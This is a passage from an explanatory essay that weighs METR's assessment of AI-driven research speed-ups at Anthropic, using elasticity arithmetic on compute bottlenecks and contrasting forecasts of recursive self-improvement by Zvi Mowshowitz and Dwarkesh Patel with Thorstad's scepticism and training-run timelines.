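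Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't yet show whether experiments are a bottleneck. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up, it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. With equal weights, that speed-up would take almost six times as much research labour at an elasticity of one half, but only three times as much at an elasticity of 1. If AI had really made researchers 12 times as productive, progress would be 3.5 times as fast at an elasticity of 1, which is above METR's whole range, and 1.85 times as fast at an elasticity of one half. So the more credible the employees' reports are, the more strongly the modest overall speed-up suggests that computing power is scarce.

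METR saw no evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further gains over the next 12 months. It is not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts fully autonomous self-improvement less than a year away. Such extrapolations can fail badly. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model in which the world's population became infinite in 2026. Population growth had been accelerating for a long time, but then it slowed. A hard takeoff would also require far more than a twofold speed-up. Anthropic would have to work 260 times as fast to fit ten years of progress at its earlier pace into two weeks.

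However, gradual progress so far does not rule out a sudden change later. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and has since, in his view, solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He expects AI to improve similarly fast at AI research because, like mathematics, it rewards persistence and many attempts.

Physical delay has little effect on any of these measurements. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October. Some of these runs may have overlapped or continued from an earlier model, but they suggest that a leading company can finish successive runs about a month apart. A month is hundreds of times longer than the roughly two hours that latency might add to a run like V4-Pro's, so Anthropic could finish runs much more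 often before signal delays limited its pace.
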